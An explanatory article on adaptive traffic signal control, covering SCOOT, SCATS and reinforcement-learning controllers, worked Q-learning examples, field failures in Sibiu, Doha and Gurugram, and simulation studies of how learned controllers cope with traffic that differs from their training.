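# Adaptive traffic control that goes wrong after deployment: causes, detection, limits and responsibility

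## What is adaptive traffic control, and what does it mean for it to learn in service?

In adaptive traffic control, a computer recalculates signal timings from current traffic measurements. The older practice is to use timings that an engineer worked out beforehand from traffic counts. Cities began to run their signals from digital computers in the early 1960s. By the start of the 1980s there were about 250 such computer-run systems, most still using timings prepared in advance, according to *SCOOT* (Hunt, Robertson and colleagues, 1981), a report on the British adaptive system of that name. SCOOT and its Australian counterpart, SCATS, now run signals in several hundred towns and cities, using decision rules that engineers wrote. A newer kind of adaptive controller, the learning controller, gets its decision rule from training on data or simulated traffic.

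Any of these controllers can make traffic worse than it was before the city installed it. How that happens depends a good deal on which parts of the controller can still change once it is in service. People use the word "learning" for controllers that differ considerably in this respect.

### A signalled junction

A phase is a set of traffic movements that can safely run at the same time and receive green together. Where a north–south road crosses an east–west road, for example, the two straight-ahead streams on the north–south road form a phase. A cycle is one complete round of the phases, typically 40 to 120 seconds long. The green split is the share of green time that each phase gets.

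Every change of phase wastes a few seconds while the last vehicles clear the junction and the next drivers react to their green. The National Academies' *Signal Timing Manual* (2015), an American handbook, calls this lost time. Each change loses roughly the same time however long the cycle is, so a larger share of a short cycle is lost. Ten lost seconds are a sixth of a 60-second cycle but a twelfth of a 120-second one. Long cycles therefore carry more traffic, but they also make drivers wait longer at red.

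Saturation flow is the rate at which a standing queue discharges while its light is green. Suppose a lane discharges one vehicle every two seconds, or 1,800 an hour. With 30 seconds of green in a 90-second cycle, it can pass 600 vehicles an hour. The lane's degree of saturation is the arriving flow divided by the flow that the green can serve, so if 540 vehicles arrive in an hour, it is 90 per cent. Hunt and colleagues treat 90 per cent as a sensible ceiling, since serious congestion becomes likely as the degree of saturation nears 100 per cent.

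Signals at neighbouring junctions also have an offset, which is the time between the start of green at one junction and at the next. Vehicles leave a green light in a bunch, called a platoon, and the offset determines whether the platoon reaches the next junction on green or on red.

To adapt to traffic, a controller needs detectors. These are usually inductive loops, coils of wire under the road surface that register when a vehicle is above them and for how long. The controller has to infer the queue from these readings, and the inference can be wrong for ordinary reasons, such as a driver parking or turning into a side street between the loop and the lights.

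### From fixed plans to learning controllers

Under fixed-time control, signals repeat a preset plan, often with different plans for the morning peak, the evening peak and the hours between. The US Federal Highway Administration's archived *Traffic Signal Timing Manual* lists as an advantage that fixed-time control needs no detectors, so broken detectors cannot affect it. But it also cannot respond to anything unplanned, and its plans become less effective as they age. When Leicester replaced timings that were about six years old at 39 sets of signals, peak journey times fell by about 16 per cent. From this and two unpublished theoretical studies, Hunt and colleagues estimated that delay increases by 3 to 5 per cent a year when a plan is left unchanged, but they said they did not know whether these cases were typical.

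Actuated control uses detectors to start and stop individual greens. A phase turns green after a vehicle arrives and stays green until the gap between vehicles exceeds a set time or the green reaches a set maximum. FHWA notes that the maximum also stops a broken detector from holding one road on green indefinitely. The length of each green varies with traffic, but the settings that govern it stay as the engineer set them.

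Adaptive control recalculates the timings themselves. (The National Academies define it more loosely, as an advanced system that does without time-of-day plans.) SCOOT, short for Split, Cycle and Offset Optimisation Technique, does the recalculation with three separate programs, all of which work in small steps:

- A few seconds before each planned change of lights, the split optimiser compares changing earlier, on schedule or later. It picks whichever gives the lowest degree of saturation on the junction's worst approach.
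- Once per cycle, the offset optimiser tests whether shifting a junction's whole timetable by a few seconds would reduce queues and stops on the adjoining streets.
- At intervals of at least two and a half minutes, the cycle optimiser lengthens or shortens the common cycle of a group of junctions, aiming to hold the busiest of them at about 90 per cent saturation.

In a network of 50 junctions, the system makes some 6,000 decisions an hour about how to split green time, and about two thirds of them leave the split unchanged. Hunt and colleagues considered small steps safer because a few bad decisions have little effect, and the system can usually identify a faulty detector before the timings go seriously wrong.

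SCATS, the Sydney Coordinated Adaptive Traffic System, adjusts the same three quantities. Its detectors send data to a central computer at the end of every green, and the computer then changes splits, cycle time and offsets, according to Transport Victoria's *Signal coordination and automation*. AITPM, an Australian association of traffic planners, explains in *Traffic Signal Management needs understanding and skills* that the aim is to equalise the degree of saturation on conflicting approaches. SCATS groups junctions into subsystems, each with one critical junction. Neighbouring subsystems can "marry" to share a cycle and "divorce" when traffic no longer justifies it, to use the terms in Transport for NSW's *Technical Direction on Traffic Signals in Microsimulation* (2018).

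SCOOT and SCATS measure traffic in different places. SCOOT's loops lie far upstream of the lights, so its model can forecast when a platoon will arrive. SCATS relies on loops at the stop line, which measure how fully traffic used the green that has just ended. Both systems depend on engineers for many of their settings. In SCOOT, for example, engineers set the saturation flows, the order of the phases, the minimum greens and the grouping of junctions, and the optimisers work within those settings.

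A learning controller replaces the engineers' decision rule with a trained one. Nearly all research on such controllers uses reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error against a numerical score. In July 2022, Chen, Fang and Sadeh wrote in *The Real Deal*, a review of the obstacles to deployment, that to their knowledge nobody had yet put a reinforcement-learning signal controller into service.

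### Reinforcement learning at one junction

In the example of the two crossing roads, the controller receives a state at each step, such as eight vehicles queuing north–south and three east–west. It then chooses an action, in this case which phase gets green for the next ten seconds. Traffic moves, new vehicles arrive, and the controller receives a reward, which might be minus the total number of vehicles now queuing. The policy is the rule that turns each state into an action, and training is a search for the policy that yields the most reward over time.

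The phrase "over time" is what makes this hard. Serving the longest queue now may be the wrong choice if a large platoon is about to arrive on the other road. Q-learning, one of the oldest methods, deals with the problem by keeping a number Q(s, a) for every state s and action a. The number estimates the total future reward from taking action a in state s and choosing the best available action ever after. After each step the program revises its estimate:

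Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

In this formula, s is the state before the decision, a the action taken, r the reward received and s′ the state that followed. a′ stands for any action available in s′, and "max" means the highest Q among those actions. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less than sooner ones. The learning rate α, a small positive number, sets how far one experience moves the estimate. The arrow means the value on the right replaces the old one.

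Suppose north–south already has green and keeps it for ten seconds. Five vehicles leave that road and one joins, while two join the other road. The queues are now four and five, so r = −9. Suppose also that the old estimate Q(s, a) was −60, the best value in the new state is −50, γ is 0.9 and α is 0.1. This step gives a value of −9 + 0.9 × (−50) = −54, which is 6 higher than the old estimate. Because α is 0.1, the program moves the estimate a tenth of the way towards −54 and stores −59.4. Over very many such steps, covering every state and action repeatedly, the estimates settle, and the policy is to choose the action with the highest Q.

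A table of these numbers soon becomes too large. Four approaches with queues of 0 to 20 vehicles already give 194,481 states, before anyone adds speeds or positions. Modern versions therefore train a neural network to produce the Q-values. Taschin, Lazraq and colleagues (2025), in *The Distribution Shift Problem in Transportation Networks using Reinforcement Learning and AI*, give the quantity that training reduces:

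( Q(s, a) − r − γ max Q(s′, a′) )²

This is the square of the bracket in the update above, so the network is trained toward the same target. But unlike in the table, all states share the network's weights (the adjustable numbers inside it), so an adjustment made for one traffic situation can shift the values for others.

The designer also chooses the reward. In the literature that Chen and colleagues draw on, 30 per cent of studies reward the controller based on queue lengths and 13 per cent based on vehicle delay. A city usually cares about more than these, including pedestrians, so the reward is normally a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the city wants.

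The mathematics also assumes that the controller observes the full state of the junction, and that the chances of moving from one state to the next never change. Real traffic constantly breaks the second assumption. Arrival rates shift and accidents happen, and Taschin and colleagues note that the learned Q-values then become obsolete. Training needs far more trial and error than would be acceptable at a real junction, so researchers do it in traffic simulators, where the traffic also differs from real traffic.

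### Three things that go by the name of learning

*Traffic Signal Control via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a review of a decade of research, credits the method with "continuous learning". The phrase fairly describes the training loop but does not establish whether the loop keeps running after installation. Product language is no clearer. Norman (2025) reported in *TRL unveils world's first AI-powered urban traffic control system* that TRL Software, which sells SCOOT, launched a version with AI in September 2025. The company claims that this version forecasts traffic up to 30 minutes ahead and uses "self-optimising algorithms". A buyer cannot tell from this whether the forecasting model keeps changing after delivery.

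We can test whether a controller learns in service by checking whether it makes the same decision today and a year from now when the inputs and stored timings are exactly the same and nobody has changed it in between.

Classic SCOOT adjusts its signal timings throughout the day and keeps a limited memory of those adjustments. Each temporary change to a green also makes a smaller permanent change to the stored value, so the split at a junction can become entirely different within several minutes. But the formula that produces these changes stays fixed, so SCOOT learns only in a loose sense of the word.

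A frozen policy also passes the test. The designer locked its rule after training. The rule may be much harder to read than SCOOT's, since no engineer wrote it and it is spread over thousands of weights, but it doesn't change while in service.

A controller that learns online fails the test because it keeps applying an update like the one above to the traffic it is controlling. What happens this year may therefore change the signal that the same two queues get next year.

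The border between these cases is less sharp than the test suggests. Hunt and colleagues hoped for a version of SCOOT that would calibrate its own saturation flows, so that it could cope with, for instance, a parked vehicle blocking part of a stop line. Such a system would be revising a number inside its own rule. An online learner is also itself a fixed program, with its weights as memory, just as SCOOT has its stored timings. The difference is therefore one of degree. In practice, the most important factor is how far the response to a given traffic situation can change without a person deciding that it should. Recalibrating one saturation flow changes the response a little, in a direction an engineer can state beforehand, whereas a network that retrains all its weights can change it in almost any way unless somebody has built in limits.

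Periodic retraining falls between a frozen policy and online learning. An operator may run a frozen policy for a month, retrain it on that month's data and install the result. The new policy then depends on traffic that the controller shaped, as in online learning, but a person can test each new version before installing it.

Many failures can occur in any of these controllers. Any controller can have wrong settings, and any that uses detectors can act on bad data. Any of them can also form a feedback loop with drivers, in which its decisions change the traffic that shapes its later decisions. This can happen even if the controller itself never changes. For example, a fixed formula that gives more green time to the busier road makes that road more attractive, so more drivers choose it and the formula gives it even more green time.

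A trained policy has two weaknesses that are milder in a hand-written formula. It may respond badly to traffic unlike the traffic it was trained on, and it may have learned to score well on a reward that does not measure what its designers wanted. Freezing the policy preserves both faults but also stops them from changing, so an engineer can reproduce them.

Only online learning can change the controller's own rule. The controller's decisions shape traffic, the traffic becomes training data, and the data change the rule that makes later decisions. This complicates approval, because a test of an online learner describes the controller only as it was that day, while a January test of a frozen policy still describes that policy in June, even if the traffic has changed.

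### Drift, and what counts as counterproductive

Drift is a gradual departure of a controller's behaviour or results from what its designer or operator intended. Either can drift without the other. Leicester's old plans behaved in June exactly as they had in January, but their results got worse because the city changed. An online learner's behaviour can drift while average delay looks fine, perhaps because the learner has begun to give too little green time to a side road that hardly affects the average.

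A controller is counterproductive when it does worse than a stated baseline on a stated measure, such as causing more delay than the timing plan it replaced. The baseline has to be explicit because traffic can get worse for reasons unrelated to the signals.

In early trials, whether SCOOT improved traffic depended on the area measured. Hunt and colleagues found no significant difference between SCOOT and the usual control across Coventry's Spon End district. Journeys through one junction there took about 15 per cent longer under SCOOT all day, and journeys through another took 11 per cent longer in the evening peak, which cancelled out gains elsewhere in the district. Over the three areas surveyed in Glasgow and Coventry together, the team's best estimate was that SCOOT cut delay by about 12 per cent.

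The age of the baseline matters as much. If a plan loses 4 per cent a year, a controller that causes 10 per cent more delay than a fresh plan would still outperform a plan left unchanged for five years. The city could truthfully report an improvement, but it could have done better by paying for new plans, which in 1981 took one to two weeks of staff time per junction. An evaluation that compares the controller only with the old plan can show whether drivers are better off than before, but judging whether the controller was worth having requires the harder test against a fresh plan.

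### Emergent, unpredicted or misconfigured

Behaviour is emergent when each part works as specified but their interaction produces something that none of them does alone. The loop between green splits and drivers' choice of route is emergent because neither the formula nor the drivers would produce it separately. Another example is the spread of congestion from a single bottleneck, when a queue grows back through the junction upstream, blocks it, and starts new queues on other streets.

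SCOOT's designers established that its offset optimiser reliably finds the best setting for each small cluster of streets around a junction. They thought it likely that a network made of such clusters would also be close to its best, but could not establish this with certainty. This difficulty arose even though SCOOT did not learn.

An emergent fault can still be foreseeable, and someone can still be responsible for it. By contrast, the faults at the two Coventry junctions were misconfiguration, caused by a few wrong settings. At the first, SCOOT ran a special green for right-turning traffic in every cycle, all day, whereas the usual control ran it only in the morning peak, and then only every second cycle. At the second, engineers had chosen one long cycle where the old plan ran two short ones, so each pedestrian who pressed the button held up the through traffic for longer. After engineers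 corrected the settings, including some saturation flows, the first junction went from 15 per cent worse to about 2 per cent worse, and the second from 11 per cent worse to 3 per cent better. Hunt and colleagues thought that more time for installation would probably have revealed the faults before the survey.

A failure is unpredicted by the designer when nobody foresaw it but an available method, such as a simulation in which drivers can change their routes, would have revealed it. An emergent failure can easily be unpredicted in this sense, because the designer may have tested only the parts, or tested the whole system against traffic that did not react to it.

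Calling a failure unpredictable in principle is a much stronger claim, and it is true less often than people tend to suppose. Nobody can write down today the rule that an online learner will apply next March, because that rule depends on traffic that nobody can forecast exactly. But a designer can still predict that the rule will change, identify many of the ways it might go wrong, and set limits that hold however it changes. Someone who calls a failure unpredictable therefore has to say whether they mean the precise event or the kind of event.

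## What has been recorded on real roads?

Cities have run adaptive signals for more than forty years, and newspapers, road agencies and engineers have documented several systems that made traffic worse or were switched off. Much less has been recorded about learning controllers. Since 2022, two research teams have reported using one on city streets, but neither team's description of its method makes clear whether the controller keeps learning there.

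### Learning controllers in service

Chen and colleagues wrote in 2022 that nobody had deployed reinforcement learning for signals, and they attributed this to researchers' habits. Papers concentrated on a new algorithm and commonly listed a street trial as future work, but neglected what a trial would need, such as a way to cope with failed detectors or lost communication between junctions.

Three years later, *FuzzyLight* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reported a controller working at 22 junctions in two cities. A fixed rule gives the next green to the phase with the most waiting vehicles. A neural network, trained by reinforcement learning, then decides only how long that green should last. The program keeps that time between a set minimum and maximum, and the minimum is the time a pedestrian needs to cross.

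The developers report the result themselves. In their abstract, they report a 48 per cent improvement in "traffic efficiency" over timings designed by experts, but in their introduction they write "up to 48%", which usually means the best result and not the typical one. They don't say in either passage how old the experts' timings were, or whether efficiency means delay, queue length or something else.

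It is also unclear whether the policy is frozen. The training algorithm updates the network after every step and randomly varies the green times to test whether longer or shorter ones work better. This could describe training that continues on the street or training that took place only in a simulator. Li and colleagues warn that trial and error in live traffic can cause congestion, which suggests that they would freeze the policy. But they also present stable performance during training as an advantage, which would matter most if the training took place at real junctions.

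In *Traffic-R1*, Zou, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe a controller built on a small language model, the kind of program behind chatbots. They trained it by reinforcement learning, first on 3,000 traffic situations for which human experts had approved the right signal, and then in a simulated network of 16 junctions. It now runs on the official traffic platform of a large, unnamed Chinese city, where it covers ten junctions used by over 55,000 drivers a day.

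Traffic-R1 mostly plans signal timings a day ahead, because regulation and safety requirements make direct control by the model infeasible, according to Zou and colleagues. A separate forecasting program, trained on 30 days of past traffic, predicts the next day's flows. Traffic-R1 drafts a timing plan from the forecast, and experts at the traffic authority review the plan before it goes into use. The model responds to live conditions only during incidents, under supervision. On an ordinary day, the control at the ten junctions is therefore closer to a fixed-time plan, updated daily, than to adaptive control.

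The team compared Traffic-R1 with manual control by human operators for six weeks, switching between the two every week and recording queues on weekday evenings from 16:00 to 19:30. The average queue was 31.3 under Traffic-R1 and 34.5 under the operators, a difference of about 9 per cent, and the maximum queue was about 4 per cent shorter under Traffic-R1. The operators' work fell from more than two hours a day to a little over half an hour. Alternating weeks is sensible because slow changes in the city's traffic affect both sides about equally. But each side got only three weeks, and the paper does not report how much the queues varied from week to week, so readers cannot judge how much of the difference is due to chance. The trial also did not compare Traffic-R1 with SCOOT or a fresh fixed plan.

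Zou and colleagues do not describe any updating of the language model in service, but they never state that it is frozen. If the operator regularly retrains the forecasting program on recent weeks, then the system as a whole is periodically retrained, with a person checking each plan. They do not say how often the operator retrains the program.

Two other systems nearly belong here. The same question is open for TRL Software's AI version of SCOOT. The other system, a learned policy on Interstate 24 in Tennessee, sets variable speed limits rather than controlling traffic signals.

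If we accept the developers' own reports, the 2022 statement is out of date. But the two deployments cover only 32 junctions, and at ten of them people approve the routine timings in advance. There is still no confirmed case of online learning at a real junction.

### Sibiu: bad from the first day

On 6 October 2026 the Romanian city of Sibiu switched on adaptive signals at two busy roundabouts while police, city officials and the installer, Swarco Traffic România, watched. Queues soon formed, and the signals were switched off after about two hours. In a statement carried by Ora de Sibiu, a local news site, the police said they had found heavier congestion than before. They had approved the signals only conditionally, and they cited this in explaining the decision to leave them off. Later that month, Ora de Sibiu's *Semafoarele inteligente din Sibiu rămân oprite* (2026) reported that the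 signals at both roundabouts were still off, while 16 of the system's 19 junctions were running.

According to Adevărul's *Semafoarele „inteligente” au picat primul test la Sibiu*, Sibiu's new lights had flashed amber for almost a year while sensors collected traffic data. The city says it used these data to configure the system and run simulations. In a statement printed in full in Ora de Sibiu's *Primăria Sibiu, după testarea semafoarelor inteligente din giratorii* (2026), the city blames the way real traffic behaved, saying that streams of vehicles interacted, drivers changed lanes, and vehicles piled up between junctions. It now plans to change road markings and signs as well as timings, so that drivers can pick their lane before they enter the roundabout.

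City hall also says that some of these situations could not have been foreseen. That may be true of the exact jams, but it is harder to believe that nobody could have foreseen this kind of problem. Drivers often change lanes inside a roundabout when the markings leave them unsure where to go, and a simulation includes this only if somebody has programmed the simulated drivers to do it.

The trial is limited evidence against adaptive control because the roundabouts previously had no signals, and fixed-time signals might have done just as badly. According to Digi24's *Poliţia Sibiu nu mai pune în funcțiune un sistem de semaforizare inteligent*, the city installed the signals so that an occasional red would let drivers from the other roads in when one stream dominates a roundabout. The city therefore intended some extra delay for the dominant stream, but Adevărul reports that traffic also thickened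 on the side streets, which the city did not intend. These reports are based on what observers saw during two late-morning hours, when drivers were encountering the signals for the first time. The city and Swarco have since begun to compare video of the trial with recordings made at the same hours on three days without signals, which should be a better test.

City hall cites the 16 junctions still in operation as evidence that the system works, but any improvement in traffic on two stretches of the route may be due more to coordinated signal timings than to adaptive control. A month before the trial, Ora de Sibiu's *Sistemul inteligent de trafic a fost pus în funcțiune la Sibiu* (2026) reported that the older signals on those stretches were running coordinated timings set by time of day, with adaptive operation to follow in stages.

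The traffic-light system in Sibiu worked badly from the first day, and nothing in the accounts suggests that learning played a part. According to Digi24, the system adjusts its green lights within set technical and safety limits, and the city attributes the problem to configuration.

### Doha: a risk that delay figures do not show

In Sibiu, anybody could see the queues. A fault that endangers people without delaying them is harder to notice. SCATS, which Doha uses at more than 450 junctions, adjusts its timings to how full the approach roads are, not to how often vehicles nearly collide.

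Nader Nezhad and Mohammed (2026), two engineers at a company in Doha, looked for signal phases associated with dangerous events. Their paper, *A Data-Driven Approach to Improve Signalised Junction Safety Using SCATS Variations*, combines signal logs, records of crashes and violations, and short videos. The phase that stood out gives green to both opposing straight-ahead streams at the same time. During this phase, a disproportionate number of drivers entered on red and came into conflict with other vehicles in quiet periods and at night. The evidence for this association is stronger than the paper's explanation of it.

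To fix this, the engineers skipped the phase when traffic was light and gave each direction its own green. SCATS can already change its settings under stated conditions, so this required no new equipment. One condition is that the degree of saturation on both opposing approaches stays below roughly 30 to 35 per cent for several cycles in a row. On critical approaches the engineers also lengthened the all-red interval, when every road has a red light, by 3 to 4 seconds. Of the 133 junctions in the programme, 98 skip the phase only in set hours, typically from 23:00 to 05:00 on weekdays, and 19 suppress at least one risky phase permanently. The engineers left out the other 16 because of junction layout or other constraints.

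After the change, red-light entries per 1,000 cycles fell by about 18 per cent at the treated junctions and stayed broadly the same at comparison junctions. Conflicts (near misses identified from video) per vehicle fell by 15 to 20 per cent. Severe conflicts, in which two vehicles were less than a second from colliding or passed the same point less than a second apart, fell by more than 25 per cent. Average delay during the hours of skipping rose by 3 to 5 per cent.

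These are the engineers' own figures for their own remedy, without margins of error. The paper omits the number of junctions in the before-and-after comparison. Because the skipped phase and the longer all-red interval came in together, nobody can tell how much each contributed. Junctions chosen for a bad record also tend to improve somewhat without treatment, since part of the bad record was bad luck. Comparison junctions correct for this only if their records were about as bad, and the paper does not give those records. The direction of the result is believable, but I would not apply the exact percentages to another city.

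The fault in Doha, like the one in Sibiu, was in how people had set up the system, although the study does not establish when the risk began. SCATS can lengthen or shorten a phase, but engineers decide which movements run together in it.

### Gurugram: overwhelmed at peak hours

The adaptive signals in Gurugram, a city near Delhi, seem to work at some hours and fail at others. The Hindustan Times reported in September 2026 that the development authority had installed 141 cameras for a system covering 111 junctions. The cameras measure traffic on each approach, and the system adjusts the green lights to match. One traffic officer told the paper that this works in steady afternoon traffic, but that officers switch to manual control in the morning and evening rush to prevent kilometre-long queues. An assistant commissioner confirmed that police often override the signals and said they follow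 no specific protocol when they do.

The cameras' short range may explain part of this. They detect vehicles within 20 to 30 metres, enough for about five cars in a lane. Once more than five cars are waiting on every approach, the system can barely distinguish a short queue from a very long one, so it has little basis for favouring one road over another. Officers also complain of sudden lane changes, motorcycles squeezing through gaps and queues that spill back from elsewhere. Better timings can do little about these queues, because cars cannot move on a green light when the road ahead is full.

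Poor maintenance may also contribute. Officials say that all the junctions and cameras work and that they have no record of a prolonged breakdown. But one official acknowledged that heavy dust can blur the cameras and that periodic breakdowns can stop detection, and the paper's reporters found one signal that was often not working. The authority keeps no separate record of maintenance calls or minor breakdowns, so it is impossible to tell from its data how many overrides follow a fault rather than ordinary congestion.

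According to the officers, congestion overwhelmed the system. The report contains no measurements of whether the officers do any better. Manual control may not be an improvement, since queues in the trial by Zou and colleagues were slightly longer under human operators than under the plans drafted by the model.

### Shutdowns: detectors, staff and money

The National Academies interviewed agencies that use adaptive systems, and about 73 per cent (30 agencies) said they would install the same system again. The share was about 90 per cent among agencies with at least 50 adaptive junctions and 47 per cent among smaller users. The survey report attributes this difference to large users having more staff, more money and more attention from vendors. Some agencies may also have become large users because they liked their system and extended it.

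A few agencies had turned their systems off, and they gave little detail about why. The survey lists these factors:

- a poor layout of detectors, along with other operational problems
- budget cuts, staff reassignments and construction work that removed many detectors, all at about the same time
- operational problems that led one agency to return most of its signals to coordinated actuated control
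- incompatibility with ramp metering, the signals that control entry to a motorway
- no operational benefit, together with faults in hardware and software

Only the combination of budget cuts, lost staff and lost detectors is clearly a failure of maintenance. A poor detector layout is a fault from the first day, and a system's inability to work with the ramp signals next to it most likely is too. The term "operational problems" is too vague to classify.

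Users in the survey also said they had not expected how much work it took to keep an adaptive system performing well after installation. One agency regretted saving money by using microwave detectors, which turned out to be extremely unreliable. Some users complained that the system unexpectedly skipped phases, which engineers in Doha had it do on purpose under stated conditions. The National Academies attribute such complaints mainly to a lack of expertise, weak local support or hardware trouble, and less to how the systems were designed to operate. The stale baseline problem also came up again, as some agencies that had replaced outdated signals wondered whether conventional coordinated control would have brought the same benefits.

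### Worse through learning

None of these accounts describes a signal controller that got worse because it learned. The small number of learning controllers would be enough to explain this, even if every failure became public. Suppose FuzzyLight and Traffic-R1 both learned online, and both teams would have reported a failure. If three in four such deployments went wrong, there would still be a one in sixteen chance that neither of these did. Two favourable reports therefore rule out very little, and it is unclear whether either controller learns in service.

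The record is weaker still because the developers of both controllers evaluated their own work. Zou and colleagues do not name the city, so outsiders cannot easily check the ten junctions later. They say that access restrictions, privacy and safety requirements, and the cost of long trials prevented them from running a longer evaluation and systematically collecting drivers' responses. A six-week trial can reveal a controller that performs badly from the start but could easily miss one that deteriorates over a year.

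Operators' records might not fill the gap. Gurugram's authority does not log minor breakdowns separately, and the agencies in the National Academies' survey gave few details even about a complete shutdown. If a controller slowly learned to give a side road too little green time, the agency might notice only that complaints were rising, go back to its old timings and record the cause as operational problems.

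Sudden failures are harder to hide. The jams in Sibiu reached the local press the same day and the national press soon after, and a learning controller that blocked a city centre would probably attract as much attention. Reporters might still describe it only as a failure of smart traffic lights, because queues look the same whatever caused them. To show that learning caused the failure, the operator would need a copy of the originally installed policy to compare its decisions with the current policy's on the same traffic.

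## What happens when traffic differs from what the controller was trained on?

Any controller that stays in service for long will encounter traffic that differs from the traffic it was trained on, for example when a new housing estate fills up or a burst pipe closes a lane. This difference is called distribution shift. The evidence on how much harm it does comes from simulators, where researchers can change the traffic and hold everything else constant.

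### Covariate shift and concept shift

Let X be the controller's input, such as the queue on each road, and Y the right choice of phase. Under covariate shift, P(X) changes, so some inputs become more common than they were in training and others rarer. The right phase for each input, described by P(Y | X), stays the same. Under concept shift, P(Y | X) changes, so the right phase for the same input is different.

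Suppose the longest queue at a junction is usually ten vehicles, but a concert one evening produces queues of twenty. The extra vehicles are of the usual types, arrive by the same roads and turn in the same proportions. The right response to a queue of twenty hasn't changed, but the controller has had little or no practice with it, a problem called covariate shift. Taschin and colleagues regard it as simply a shortage of data, which designers can fix, where possible, by adding busier evenings to the training.

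Now suppose that a road upstream closes and its drivers divert to the east–west road of the same junction. The detectors report eight vehicles queuing north–south and three east–west, as on any other morning. Usually the three would become five in the next ten seconds, but today they will become ten. The input is familiar, yet the response that worked in training may now be wrong, so this is concept shift. (Taschin and colleagues list a third kind, label shift, in which the mix of right answers changes, but they give no traffic case of it.)

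Most real changes combine the two. On the evening of the concert, a queue of eight vehicles also grows faster than usual, so the right response to it may change as well. Whether it does depends partly on what the controller observes. If the controller also observes the arrival rate, a queue of eight on a busy evening is a different input from a queue of eight on a quiet one, and the trained rule can treat them differently.

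Korecki (2022), in *Adaptability and sustainability of machine learning approaches to traffic signal control*, illustrates this with road length. Five cars cover half of a 50-metre lane but all of a 25-metre lane, where the next arrival may block the junction behind. A controller that counts cars receives the same input in both cases, while Korecki's controller receives the share of the lane that is covered. Korecki trained it on a simple street grid, stopped all learning, and then ran it on irregular networks with different traffic, where it achieved shorter average travel times than the rival methods.

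### How learned values become obsolete

Changed traffic hurts a Q-learning controller because of what the Q-values contain. At the end of successful training, each one satisfies

Q(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) ]

where the sum runs over every state s′ that might come next and P(s′ | s, a) is the transition probability, the chance of reaching s′ after taking action a in state s. The controller stores only the left-hand side. The probabilities that held during training are mixed into the stored numbers, and if they change on the road, the numbers stay as they were.

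Suppose the junction has eight vehicles queuing north–south and three east–west. In training, the policy learned a value of −54 for keeping the north–south green for another ten seconds and −58 for switching, so it keeps the green. After the closure upstream, keeping the green for those ten seconds leaves queues of four and ten, which gives a reward of −14. If the best value now attainable from there is −75, keeping the green is worth −14 + 0.9 × (−75) = −81.5. If switching is now worth −70, it is clearly better, but a frozen policy still compares −54 with −58 and keeps the green.

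Adding closures to the training may not fix this, because the policy has no input that differs when the road is closed. If the road was closed in a tenth of the training hours, the stored values would settle roughly at the weighted averages, which are −56.75 for keeping the green and −59.2 for switching. The policy would still keep the green, which would be wrong during every closure.

### How far has traffic moved?

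To predict when a controller will struggle, engineers need a number for how different two traffic patterns are. For single flows they already use the GEH statistic, which compares two flows A and B in vehicles per hour:

GEH = √( 2 (A − B)² / (A + B) )

If a movement carried 400 vehicles an hour in training and now carries 520, the difference is 120, and GEH is √(28,800 / 920), or about 5.6. Two flows are usually treated as equivalent only if GEH is below 5, so this change counts as substantial. A small flow can change by a larger percentage than a big one before GEH reaches 5. A rise from 20 to 40 vehicles an hour doubles the flow but gives a GEH of only 3.7, while a rise from 2,000 to 2,240, or 12%, gives 5.2.

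Taschin and Tonguz (2025) extend the idea to whole traffic patterns in *Quantifying Distribution Shift in Traffic Signal Control with Histogram-Based GEH Distance*. They divide an hour into five-minute intervals and count the vehicles making each movement, such as a left turn from the north, in each interval. For each pair of counts a and b, they compute √( (a − b)² / (a + b) ). The distance for a movement is the number of intervals in which the result exceeds 5.

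The threshold looks like the standard one but is much less sensitive. Dropping the factor of 2 divides every value by about 1.4, and using five-minute counts instead of hourly flows divides it by about another 3.5 (the square root of 12). For steady traffic, a value of 5 on this measure therefore corresponds to an hourly GEH of about 24.5. The flows of 400 and 520 an hour become five-minute counts of about 33 and 43, which give a value of 1.1. A steady flow of 400 an hour would have to rise to about 1,060 to reach the threshold.

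Some of this insensitivity is justified because vehicles arrive partly at random, so five-minute counts vary even when the underlying flow is constant. Two counts from the same flow will differ by more than 1 on this measure about a third of the time, but almost never by more than 5. The high threshold filters out this noise, but it also misses a simultaneous 30 per cent rise in traffic on every movement, and any alarm based on the distance has to allow for that.

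### Twenty kinds of traffic at one junction

Taschin and Tonguz tested how controllers handle traffic that differs from their training traffic, using a simulated four-way junction. They generated 20 scenarios of 4,000 vehicles each, some with traffic spread evenly over the movements and others with most of it on a few. They compared FRAP++, a Q-learning controller that compares signal phases by their average demand per lane, with a standard American actuated controller. For each scenario, they trained a FRAP++ controller and calibrated an actuated one, then ran both on all 20 scenarios, for 400 evaluations per type.

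Both types of controller did worse as the distance grew, with longer travel times and fewer vehicles getting through. Travel time correlated more strongly with distance for FRAP++ than for the actuated controller. Taschin and Tonguz suggest that a learning controller degrades more sharply when conditions change because training fits it closely to one pattern, whereas engineers tune actuated control to broad patterns. That is plausible, but the stronger correlation does not establish it, because travel time could follow distance very closely while rising only a little.

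Some of the correlation may also be unrelated to training, because a scenario that puts most of its vehicles on a few movements is far from most of the others and is probably hard for any controller, including one trained on it. Every scenario had 4,000 vehicles, so the experiment covers changes in the mix of traffic but not growth. The vehicles also set off at random times within the hour, apparently without planned bursts, so the experiment does not really test the claim that short intervals help by picking up brief spikes.

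### MetaLight, a controller built to adapt

If a trained policy fits one traffic pattern too closely, a designer might instead train one that adapts easily. MetaLight, which Zang and colleagues introduced in 2020, looks for starting weights from which a few updates on data from a new junction will produce a good policy. During training, the program adapts a copy of the network to each scenario, checks how well the copies perform, and moves the shared starting weights in the direction that would have improved their performance.

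Taschin and colleagues trained MetaLight on 25 scenarios at one simulated junction and tested it on five others. Three of these had a different mix of movements, and two had a mix similar to the training scenarios but 30 per cent more traffic. They compared MetaLight with a FRAP++ controller trained from scratch on the same traffic it was tested on. Journeys took 4 to 5 per cent longer with MetaLight in three scenarios, 12 per cent longer in another, and 22 per cent longer in the worst, where they averaged 97 seconds instead of 79.

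The 22 per cent is therefore MetaLight's shortfall against FRAP++, a controller trained specifically for the test conditions. The comparison did not include actuated control, which most cities use, so MetaLight might still have outperformed it. Adapting MetaLight also took about two minutes, compared with about two hours to train FRAP++.

The shortfall probably arises because each Q-value depends on the values of later states. In the example of the closed road, the program must learn the later state's value of −75 before it can correct the value of the state before it. Each round of updates carries a correction back by about one step, so MetaLight's handful of rounds may be too few when the new values differ greatly from the old ones. Consistent with this, Taschin and colleagues found that extra rounds helped, but only up to three, after which travel times rose again.

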